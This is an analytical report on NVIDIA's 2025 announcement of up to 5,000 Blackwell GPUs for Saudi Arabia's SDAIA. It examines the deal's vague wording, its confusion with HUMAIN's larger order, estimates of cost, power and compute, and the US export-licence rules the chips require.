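# NVIDIA's 2025 deal to supply Blackwell GPUs to Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority (SDAIA)

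## What NVIDIA and SDAIA announced in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh, the US chip designer NVIDIA said that it and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) would deploy up to 5,000 of its Blackwell chips for a "sovereign AI factory". NVIDIA also announced a far larger deal that day with another Saudi buyer, the state-owned company HUMAIN. Many accounts of the visit conflate the two deals.

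The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations in parallel. Training and running AI models mostly involves arithmetic that suits GPUs, and developers link thousands of them to work on one model. Blackwell was NVIDIA's current generation of GPUs in 2025. It includes the B200 and the later B300, which NVIDIA sells with its Grace processor as the GB300.

"AI factory" is NVIDIA's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. On its developer site, NVIDIA describes it as a place that "manufactures intelligence at scale". In Arab News' *AI factories will power Saudi Arabia's next phase of digital transformation* (2026), Marc Domenech, an NVIDIA vice president, contrasted AI factories with older data centres, which store, process and distribute information. "AI factory" is a marketing term and implies no particular size. "Sovereign AI" means AI computing, data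 and models that a state keeps under its own control, usually on its own territory.

SDAIA is the Saudi government body for data and AI. It developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and had a cluster of NVIDIA GPUs before this deal. HUMAIN belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and was newly formed in May 2025.

### The wording of the SDAIA item

NVIDIA (2025) announced the SDAIA deal in two sentences of a press release on Saudi Arabia as a whole, listing it fourth of five initiatives. NVIDIA wrote that it and SDAIA "will deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs", which are to make up the sovereign AI factory, and that the two partners would "enable smart city solutions". It also said they would train scientists and engineers from government and universities.

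NVIDIA wrote that it and SDAIA would "deploy" the GPUs. It did not write that SDAIA had ordered or bought anything, or that NVIDIA would sell the GPUs. It did write, in the same list, that HUMAIN "is making a major investment".

"Up to 5,000" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a cluster of 500 Blackwell GPUs would be consistent with it. The natural number to use in judging whether the parties have carried out the deal is 5,000, but NVIDIA never said that the cluster would reach that number.

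The smart-city phrase is even vaguer. It usually means using sensors, cameras and data to run traffic, utilities and other services, but NVIDIA named no city, agency or product. It is also unclear from the sentence whether the smart-city work would run on the 5,000 GPUs or alongside them.

The training is to cover "physical AI", meaning models that control robots, vehicles and other machines, and "agentic AI", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. NVIDIA gave no number of trainees for SDAIA, though elsewhere in the list it promised to train thousands of developers across the country. The courses do not need 5,000 new GPUs, so holding them would fulfil one part of the announcement but would not show that any chips had arrived.

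A notice at the end of the release covers forward-looking statements, meaning statements about what a company expects to happen. In it, NVIDIA invokes the "safe harbor" in two US securities laws, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Broadly, the safe harbor protects a company from investors' lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, provided the company marked it as a forecast and warned of the risks. NVIDIA wrote that such statements "are not guarantees of future performance" and that it has no obligation to update them except where the law requires it. The notice mentions HUMAIN by name but covers SDAIA only through general wording about NVIDIA's collaborations with third parties.

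NVIDIA attached almost the same notice to its separate HUMAIN release, so the notice isn't evidence of doubt about this particular deal. But NVIDIA only stated an intention, put a cap on it and disclaimed any general duty to report a change. If the parties later cut the project to 1,000 GPUs or dropped it, NVIDIA might never announce it, because an order of this size is probably too small for a company as large as NVIDIA to have to report separately. NVIDIA's silence is therefore weak evidence of whether the project is going ahead as planned.

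Much else is missing. NVIDIA gave:

- no price;
- no GPU model within the Blackwell generation;
- no site and no delivery date;
- no indication of who would pay for the chips or who would operate the data centre;
- no mention of an export licence, the US government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer abroad, although chips of this class need one.

The release gives no date or site for the project, so outside observers can't tell whether it is late or which building to watch. In the release, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, spoke only of SDAIA's commitment to innovation and the aims of Vision 2030, the Saudi plan for an economy less dependent on oil.

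### Contract, memorandum or neither

Saudi officials had a chance to fill these gaps the next day, Wednesday 14 May, when Alghamdi met Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and chief executive, in Riyadh. Leaders MENA's *SDAIA, NVIDIA Explore Partnership Opportunities in Data, AI* carries an account of the meeting from the Saudi Press Agency, the state news service. The two sides discussed strengthening their cooperation, including on "existing tech projects", as well as training and the exchange of expertise. The account contains no mention of a signing, a contract or a number of GPUs, which is odd because NVIDIA had put a figure on the partnership the day before.

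SDAIA signed documents with other companies that week. Gad (2025), in *SDAIA pacts with US tech giants to reshape AI future in Kingodm*, counted six memoranda of understanding from the Saudi-US Investment Forum, the business meeting that accompanied Trump's visit. A memorandum of understanding records an intention to cooperate and usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything. SDAIA's six partners were the chip designer AMD, Rackspace Technology, DataDirect Networks, WEKA, Pure Storage and Palo Alto Networks. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia forges ahead in AI and tech through US partnerships* (2025) has a shorter list with four of the same names, and neither list includes NVIDIA.

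Alghamdi signed the AMD memorandum with Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which competes with NVIDIA in GPUs. Its stated aim was to explore the possibility of AI data centres that run on AMD technology, according to DC Post MEA's *SDAIA Partners With AMD To Boost Saudi Arabia's AI Ecosystem*. No number of chips was made public. NVIDIA's deal with SDAIA did have a public number, but no signed document was reported.

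At another investment forum, in Washington in November 2025, SDAIA signed seven more agreements with US firms. Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* (2025) lists the firms as Supermicro, Dell, Accenture, Cisco, Boomi, SambaNova and GitLab. Supermicro and Dell both build servers around NVIDIA GPUs, so either could in principle supply the machines for SDAIA's AI factory, but the article doesn't connect their agreements with the 5,000 GPUs.

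NVIDIA's absence from the US government's list of deals is very weak evidence, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* presented the list as only "a few" of the deals and also left out HUMAIN. NVIDIA's absence from SDAIA's lists is better evidence, since SDAIA was publicising agreements with much less prominent companies and had every reason to publicise one with NVIDIA.

In the fifth item of its release, NVIDIA also stated without qualification that Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the Saudi oil company, "will develop AI computing infrastructure". But Aramco, in its own list of the forum's deals, classed its arrangement with NVIDIA as a memorandum of understanding. The word "will" in NVIDIA's release therefore does not indicate a binding contract.

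SDAIA may still have had a purchase contract. It had been working with NVIDIA for more than a year, and an older agreement may have covered the new chips, leaving nothing to sign in Riyadh. The Saudi Press Agency's mention of existing projects is consistent with this. But the public evidence shows only a statement of intent, and whether a purchase contract exists is unknown.

### HUMAIN's larger deal, and how the press merged the two

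HUMAIN's item comes first in the same list, and it is a good deal more specific.

| | SDAIA | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPUs | Up to 5,000 | Several hundred thousand |
| First phase | Not stated | 18,000 GB300s |
| GPU model | Not stated, beyond "Blackwell" | GB300 for the first phase |
| Electrical capacity | Not stated | Up to 500 megawatts |
| Period | Not stated | Five years |
| Price | Not stated | Not stated |
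| Site | Not stated | Not stated, beyond Saudi Arabia |

Even if SDAIA received all 5,000 GPUs, it would have just over a quarter as many as HUMAIN's first phase, and perhaps one or two per cent of HUMAIN's eventual total. NVIDIA (2025) also published a separate release that day on the HUMAIN partnership, with the same figures and no mention of SDAIA. HUMAIN's terms changed in November 2025, when it and NVIDIA announced plans for up to 600,000 GPUs over three years across Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

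The SDAIA item received little news coverage beside the larger HUMAIN deal. Arab News' *Nvidia to send 18,000 AI chips to Saudi Arabia* (2025) covers only HUMAIN's first phase. *Aramco Signs MOUs Worth Up to $90 Billion*, in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, describes NVIDIA's announcement as one that included Aramco and HUMAIN. Trade sites such as Semiconductor Digest included the SDAIA sentences because they reprinted the full release.

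Other writers treated SDAIA's part as HUMAIN's, which is more misleading than leaving it out. insideHPC's *Saudi Arabia Unveils AI Deals with NVIDIA, AMD, Cisco, AWS* (2025) attributes the Saudi partnerships with all four US companies to HUMAIN. The clearest case is *Slew of deals highlight a renewed and reinforced Saudi-US partnership* (Dajani, 2025), which describes HUMAIN's 18,000 chips and 500 megawatts and then quotes Alghamdi "regarding the partnership". In NVIDIA's release, Alghamdi began by saying that the partnership reflected SDAIA's commitment. Dajani quotes only his next sentence, which does not name SDAIA, and never mentions the 5,000 GPUs. A reader would conclude that the head of SDAIA was welcoming a purchase by HUMAIN.

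Readers cannot tell whether a report that NVIDIA chips have reached "Saudi Arabia", or that Washington has approved chips for "the Saudis", concerns SDAIA's order unless it names the buyer. The SDAIA and HUMAIN deals have different buyers and different announced quantities, and neither of NVIDIA's releases describes SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs as part of HUMAIN's total.

### The plan of September 2024

SDAIA had published the figure of 5,000 GPUs eight months before NVIDIA announced it in Riyadh. In a press release of 12 September 2024, SDAIA (2024) described plans to expand its existing DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's ready-designed cluster of GPU servers. The expansion would use NVIDIA's newest technology, "including the upcoming NVIDIA Blackwell architecture", and SDAIA expected it "to eventually grow to over 5,000 GPUs". The result would be one of the largest high-performance computing centres in the Middle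 East and North Africa. Most of the rest of the release covered NVIDIA software for developers building applications on ALLaM.

The collaboration began before 2025. Alghamdi and Huang had met in Riyadh around the time of a smart-city forum that SDAIA held there in February 2024, in which NVIDIA took part. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA, NVIDIA Presidents Discuss Computing Power Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*, which drew on the Saudi Press Agency, the two organisations were already launching a multi-year programme to establish a supercomputing platform, whose planned uses included language technology and computer vision. The 2025 announcement also paired NVIDIA chips with smart cities, the subject of the 2024 forum.

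NVIDIA did not mention the SuperPOD or the earlier plan in May 2025, but it seems safe to infer that both announcements concern the same project. They involve the same parties, the same chip generation and about 5,000 GPUs, and it would be strange for SDAIA to plan two separate clusters of that size with the same supplier without ever distinguishing them.

The wording changed from "over" 5,000 GPUs in 2024 to "up to" 5,000 in 2025, but the two figures may not count the same thing. SDAIA's 2024 sentence can be read as giving the size of the whole cluster after the expansion, including older GPUs, whereas NVIDIA's 2025 figure covers only Blackwell GPUs. On that reading, the plan did not shrink, because 5,000 Blackwell GPUs added to those SDAIA already had would bring the total to over 5,000. If both figures cover the same GPUs, the new wording suggests a retreat, from a number SDAIA expected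 to exceed to an upper limit. SDAIA has not published a breakdown that would settle the question, and its 2024 wording, which included "eventually", was hardly a firm commitment.

The May 2025 announcement therefore added little that was new, and no computing power beyond what SDAIA had already said it expected. NVIDIA endorsed SDAIA's number, specified that all the chips would be Blackwells, and added the training in physical and agentic AI. It also referred to sovereign AI factories instead of supercomputing, and made the announcement during a presidential visit, which gave an existing plan a much larger audience.

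The 2025 announcement is narrower than the 2024 plan about which chips count towards delivery. The GPUs in SDAIA's original SuperPOD predate the deal, so they can't count towards it. If SDAIA enlarged the cluster to 5,000 GPUs but many were from older generations, it could come close to meeting the 2024 plan and still fall well short of the 5,000 Blackwells that NVIDIA announced in Riyadh.

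## How large the order is and what it is for

The number of chips is enough to roughly estimate what the SDAIA deal would cost and how much power it would need. The estimate requires assuming that SDAIA gets all 5,000 GPUs, and it shrinks in proportion if SDAIA gets fewer. It also requires assuming a GPU model, and the B200 is a reasonable choice. Using the B300 instead would change only some of the results.

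### Cost and power

In a November 2025 Reuters report on US export approvals, Singh and Sanders estimated that 35,000 Blackwell chips would cost $1 billion, though they noted that prices vary. That is about $28,600 per chip, or $143 million for 5,000. Their estimate was for GB300s, and they did not say whether it included servers and networking.

A complete data centre seems to cost far more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the first phase of SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capital cost of $9.1 billion, with about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. At the same cost per GPU, 5,000 would come to about $410 million. SDAIA could spend less by using a building it already has, but it would have less bargaining power than a customer buying 110,000 GPUs at once.

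Power use is easier to estimate. A server with eight B200s draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, and 5,000 GPUs would fill 625 of these servers. The B300 version draws about 14 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B300*, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimate. Network switches, storage and cooling also need power. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate the whole facility's peak demand.

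The Blackwell part of HUMAIN's planned expansion implies about 12 megawatts for SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* lists 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300s, which are Blackwell GPUs, and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Scaling from the whole expansion gives a higher figure, about 16 megawatts, because Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, needs more power per GPU.

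| Basis of the estimate | What the power covers | Per GPU | 5,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's rating for a B200 server | Servers only | 1.8 kW | 8.9 MW |
| First phase of Colossus 2 | All computing equipment | 2.2 kW | 10.9 MW |
| HUMAIN's planned B300s | Not stated | 2.3 kW | 11.7 MW |
| HUMAIN's whole expansion | Not stated | 3.1 kW | 15.6 MW |

With cooling, SDAIA would need between 11 and 15 megawatts, about 3 per cent of the 480 megawatts planned for Hexagon, the government data centre that SDAIA began building in Riyadh in January 2026. The GPUs could fit in a small part of Hexagon or in an older building, and satellite pictures would probably not reveal them. Epoch AI generally tracks sites of about 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so the absence of an SDAIA cluster from its data would be weak evidence that none exists.

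### What the cluster could train

NVIDIA rates eight B200s together at 36 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, and the speed without it is half the listed figure, according to NVIDIA's footnote. Each GPU is therefore rated at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, which matches the figure in Lenovo Press's product guide. The B300 has the same 16-bit rating.

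GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run never reaches their rated speed. A common assumption is that it reaches 40% of that speed, which looks slightly low for SDAIA. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) reports that SDAIA's Arabic model was trained at 135 to 167 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 43 to 54% of the rated speed of the older A100 GPUs used. But that training used at most 1,024 GPUs, and keeping 5,000 busy is harder.

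Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a three-month run would give:

5,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the B200 performs twice as fast, could nearly double this.

A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. Combined with an older guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, this implies a model of about 540 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The largest ALLaM model in the 2024 paper had 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024, took about 3.0 × 10^25 operations. So SDAIA could in principle train a model as large as a leading 2024 model, if it had the staff and the data.

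It could not match the leading models of 2026. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 14 times as many. Developers rarely publish these figures now, but outside estimates for the newest models are higher. Vladimir Nesov suggests 1.3 × 10^27 in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates the same number from about 300 megawatts of chips running for three months, also at 40% utilization. SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs would need about nine years to perform that many operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

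The gap in hardware is wider. Epoch AI measures clusters in equivalents of the H100, NVIDIA's leading GPU before Blackwell. Its figures for Colossus 2 imply that each Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s, so SDAIA would have the equivalent of about 12,600 H100s. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a figure of 1.5 million for November. SDAIA's cluster would be about 1% as large as Colossus 2.

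Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a cluster that arrives a year late is about a fifth as large relative to the largest training runs. NVIDIA projects that its newer Rubin GPUs can match the training performance of B200s with a quarter as many chips. If that holds, 1,250 Rubins would match SDAIA's 5,000 Blackwells in training.

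### Why serving a model is a different calculation

A trained language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory. The speed of those reads usually limits how fast the model can write. Nesov calculates that a B200 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory. A model that filled that memory could therefore produce only about 40 tokens a second in any one conversation, however fast the chip's arithmetic, unless it guessed several tokens at once.

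But a single reading can serve many conversations together. Total output depends on how many people are using the model, how long their conversations are and how large the model is, so there is no single figure for what 5,000 GPUs could serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips for serving models by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic (*Our latest work*, 2026). The choice of GPU matters more for serving a model than for training one, because eight B300s have 2.1 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.4 for eight B200s.

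By a rough calculation, basic chat for all of Saudi Arabia might occupy less than a tenth of SDAIA's cluster. NVIDIA gives a cost of about $0.02 per million tokens for running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on Blackwell systems. If each of the country's roughly 35 million residents used 10,000 tokens a day, the cost at that rate would be about $7,000 a day. SDAIA's chips alone, at $143 million spread over five years, would cost about $78,000 a day. NVIDIA's rate is a seller's best case for an inexpensive model, and a larger model or a very uneven load would cost several times more. Even so, SDAIA would need heavier work than chat to keep 5,000 GPUs busy.

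### Arabic models, and ALLaM's move to HUMAIN

The best-documented reason for SDAIA to want more GPUs was to develop Arabic models. Its National Center for AI developed one called ALLaM, which was the focus of SDAIA's 2024 announcement with NVIDIA.

Bari and colleagues trained four models. Three started from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The fourth had 7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. The team had access to between 128 and 1,024 A100s and estimated that it used 5 million GPU-hours over the whole period. At the speeds they reported, that is 2.4 to 3.0 × 10^24 operations, which 5,000 B200s could do in about a week. Assuming six operations per parameter per training token, the four published models account for perhaps a quarter of that total, and the rest presumably went on experiments and tuning.

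The GPUs would therefore let a team repeat the ALLaM effort many times a year, but they wouldn't supply more Arabic text. Bari and colleagues collected 540 billion Arabic tokens, half of them machine-translated from English. A 540-billion-parameter model would need about 20 times as much text, most of it in other languages or machine-made. SDAIA's advantage was its access to the state. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile ALLaM's training data, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025).

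Since then ALLaM has moved to HUMAIN. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes HUMAIN as a merger of several operations, including SDAIA's model development team. In August 2025 HUMAIN launched a chat app that runs on its own infrastructure and uses ALLaM 34B, which it called its flagship model and said built on SDAIA's earlier ones (HUMAIN, 2025). SDAIA's older 7-billion-parameter model is now also hosted under HUMAIN's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* still credits SDAIA as the developer.

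Accounts differ on who built the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* calls it the first ALLaM model that HUMAIN built, whereas *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes it as a model from SDAIA's family that HUMAIN adopted. In both accounts, HUMAIN runs the model.

This removes much of the case for a large SDAIA training cluster. HUMAIN launched in the same month that NVIDIA announced the 5,000 GPUs, so SDAIA was promised far more computing power than it had ever used on ALLaM just as it was losing the people who had used that power. SDAIA could still adapt ALLaM for particular ministries or lend the GPUs to HUMAIN. But NVIDIA did not mention ALLaM or Arabic in the part of its announcement about SDAIA, and the plan may have shifted from Arabic models to general government computing.

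### Government services and smart cities

SDAIA already runs national digital services, including Tawakkalna, an app that holds residents' identity documents and gives them access to government services. It could use the new GPUs to run assistants that answer questions, or models that read applications and check documents. The strongest argument for a sovereign cluster is that ministries may not want to send confidential records to a foreign company's cloud.

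However, HUMAIN now offers much the same thing. The Ministry of Commerce is among the first customers of its B300 cloud and uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. HUMAIN said the cloud's utilisation was above 90 per cent, which suggests there is enough demand for a second government cluster. But because HUMAIN's cloud is already running, a ministry doesn't have to wait for SDAIA's.

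SDAIA's smart-city work includes Baseer, a platform that uses cameras and computer vision to manage crowds during the Hajj pilgrimage. A central cluster could train better vision models and analyse footage from many sites together, but much video analysis runs on small processors near the cameras and doesn't need Blackwell GPUs.

The same technology can be used for surveillance. Software that counts people in a crowd can be adapted fairly easily to follow one of them, and SDAIA also handles identity records that could be used to identify that person by face. More computing power would make it easier to search large amounts of footage. SDAIA could use the 5,000 GPUs this way, but the announcements contain no evidence that it plans to, and neither NVIDIA nor SDAIA linked the GPUs to Tawakkalna or Baseer in them.

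SDAIA points to its published AI ethics principles, which cover privacy and fairness, and to the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. The law restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, but it allows public bodies to process data without consent for security purposes. SDAIA also enforces the law, so the main legal safeguard for its own systems depends on SDAIA supervising itself.

### Physical AI, agents and scientists

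The link between the GPUs and physical AI is weak. Physical AI is one subject of the promised training, but NVIDIA assigned the simulation work to HUMAIN, which is to install Omniverse Cloud, NVIDIA's system for testing robots and other machines in virtual copies of real places. SDAIA's GPUs could train physical AI models, but neither party has named a robot, vehicle or factory that would use them.

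Agentic AI suits the hardware better than simple chat does, because an agent works through many steps and can use many times more tokens than a chat reply. In 2024 SDAIA said that Saudi companies would get access to NVIDIA's templates for building agents and to software for restricting a model's output. A cluster of 5,000 GPUs would let SDAIA run agents for many ministries at once, which could use capacity that chat would leave idle.

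Which GPU SDAIA receives matters a lot to scientists, because simulations of weather, fluids or molecules often need 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise. Eight B200s are rated at 296 trillion such operations a second, and eight B300s at only 10 trillion. A B300 cluster would suit university researchers who train AI models but would be poor for much traditional scientific computing, although SDAIA planned in 2024 to build one of the region's largest high-performance computing centres. With either GPU, researchers would have plenty of computing power to learn on, since a single eight-GPU server is enough to adapt a small model and SDAIA would have 625 of them.

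## The US export licence the chips require

NVIDIA needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to lawfully ship Blackwell GPUs to SDAIA. This was true when NVIDIA announced the deal in May 2025 and was still true in December 2026. Between those dates, the US government abandoned one set of chip rules, wrote another and approved a large order for HUMAIN, but it has not publicly approved an order for SDAIA.

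### How the licensing works

US export rules list sensitive products under codes, and the most powerful AI chips have the code 3A090.a. A chip's code depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The main threshold for 3A090.a is 4,800, and any Blackwell GPU that SDAIA might buy for a data centre is far above it.

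The rule still applies if the GPUs are installed in servers before shipping, because the servers have their own export-control code. It also applies to chips made in Taiwan, where NVIDIA mostly makes them. US rules cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and this provision still applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

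The destination then determines whether the chip needs a licence. The US government sorts countries into groups, and Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls on AI chips, which had mainly targeted China, to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except some close US partners. Saudi Arabia was not exempt, so exporters needed a licence to send it advanced AI chips once the new rules took effect on 17 November 2023.

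The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence. For SDAIA's order, that would be NVIDIA or whichever company sells the finished servers. The application has to identify the buyer, the end user, the product, the quantity and the intended use. NVIDIA's announcement omitted several of these details, including the GPU model, so the exporter would have had to settle them before applying.

BIS reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments. *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (Semafor, 2024) quotes a Commerce spokesperson describing this as "a rigorous interagency process". Officials look at who controls the end user, whether the stated use is believable, and whether the chips could end up serving someone else, above all in China. The rules allow 90 days for a decision or a referral to the president, not counting time BIS spends waiting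 for answers from the applicant. HUMAIN's approval came about six months after NVIDIA announced its deal, though the date of the application is not public.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips, security standards for the building and regular reports. These can be demanding. For example, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a data centre seeking a special authorisation under the January 2025 rule would have had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud security, along with requirements on ownership, suppliers and staff.

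A licence also covers only the parties and uses it specifies. US rules control transfers within a country as well as exports to it, so if BIS licensed GPUs for one Saudi organisation, that organisation could not simply hand them to another.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its quotas

SDAIA was waiting for US permission well before the Riyadh announcement. In September 2024 Abdulrahman Tariq Habib, a deputy chief executive of SDAIA, told CNBC that he expected Saudi Arabia to get NVIDIA's H200s, the generation before Blackwell, "within the next year" (Newsio, *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips*). That same week, SDAIA published its plan for a Blackwell cluster, although it had no permission to receive Blackwell chips.

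The legal requirement for a licence is older than May 2024, the date CNBC gave for it. Washington probably became less willing to grant licences in 2024, when Semafor wrote that the US had curtailed shipments "earlier this year".

In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies, and gave most other countries a quota measured in TPP. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule as partly a response to growing interest in AI chips from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

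Saudi Arabia's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. This is consistent with the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under which a country could double its cap, to as many as 100,000 advanced GPUs, by signing a security agreement with Washington, which implies an ordinary cap of about 50,000. The rule also exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year.

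| | TPP | Equivalent in B200s |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 36,000 | 1 |
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | About 750 |
| SDAIA's order, if it gets the maximum | 180 million | 5,000 |
| National quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 21,900 |

SDAIA's order would have needed a licence because it was nearly seven times the exemption's limit, and it would have used 23 per cent of the national quota. B300 chips would use about one and a half times as much, because the rules count a chip's highest result in any number format and the B300 is faster in 4-bit arithmetic.

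According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its quota. An order of SDAIA's size would have fitted well within the quota if SDAIA had applied early. But SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs and the 18,000 in HUMAIN's first phase would together have exceeded it, even if each of HUMAIN's chips counted for no more than a B200. HUMAIN could have applied for a special authorisation with an allocation separate from the country's.

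### What the withdrawal changed

Exporters would have had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the day of the Riyadh announcements, the Commerce Department said that it would rescind and replace the rule. This removed only the quotas and the worldwide part of the licence requirement. BIS went on enforcing the requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Saudi Arabia was still in D:4, so the chips still needed a licence.

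The withdrawal helped HUMAIN far more than SDAIA. HUMAIN wanted several hundred thousand GPUs, more than any ordinary national quota would have allowed. SDAIA's order was small enough to fit within a quota and would have had a presumption of approval. After the withdrawal, much depended on what the administration would negotiate.

The legal position remained unsettled for 18 months because Commerce had announced the change in a press release without amending the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, in November 2025 to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule". SDAIA's chips needed a licence whether or not the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force.

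On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restored the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule exempts US companies from the requirement in the five added countries, subject to reporting, but not in Saudi Arabia.

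The new rule would also restrict SDAIA after its chips arrived. A data centre now needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 330 B200s, or 7 per cent of SDAIA's planned cluster. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. SDAIA could still run the whole cluster for Saudi ministries, but it would need another licence from BIS to rent a large part of it to a Chinese company.

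The UAE no longer faces most of these requirements. In July 2026 BIS removed it from D:4, and the Emirati government and approved companies can now get AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). An Emirati counterpart of SDAIA could therefore order 5,000 B200s without applying to BIS. Saudi Arabia does not seem to have had similar treatment. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reviewed both countries' access to chips in mid-November and mentioned the relaxation only for the UAE.

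### The approval for HUMAIN

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic AI Partnership during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The partnership is a political framework, and an exporter still needs a licence for each buyer.

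On 19 November the Commerce Department announced that it had approved exports to HUMAIN and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department wrote that both could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which probably means 35,000 each. Even if each GB300 counted only as much as a B200, HUMAIN's allowance alone would be 1.26 billion TPP, well above Saudi Arabia's quota under the abandoned rule.

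Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors but Commerce did not publish. The licences may also have required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. If BIS asked the same of SDAIA, a cluster costing $410 million would require another $410 million in the United States. The Saudi state could afford this, but it would be an odd use of a data authority's budget, whereas HUMAIN was already planning data centres in both countries.

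Commerce did not mention SDAIA. It wrote that it would continue to support exports to Saudi Arabia "beyond today's announcement", so the statement doesn't rule out earlier or later approvals.

### What this leaves possible for SDAIA

Commerce may have licensed SDAIA's GPUs without announcing it. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest, and in 2024 Commerce told Semafor that it "cannot speak to specific licenses or transactions". Commerce did announce its approvals for HUMAIN and G42, but those were a diplomatic showpiece. An approval for 5,000 GPUs would have been much less newsworthy, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no licence exists.

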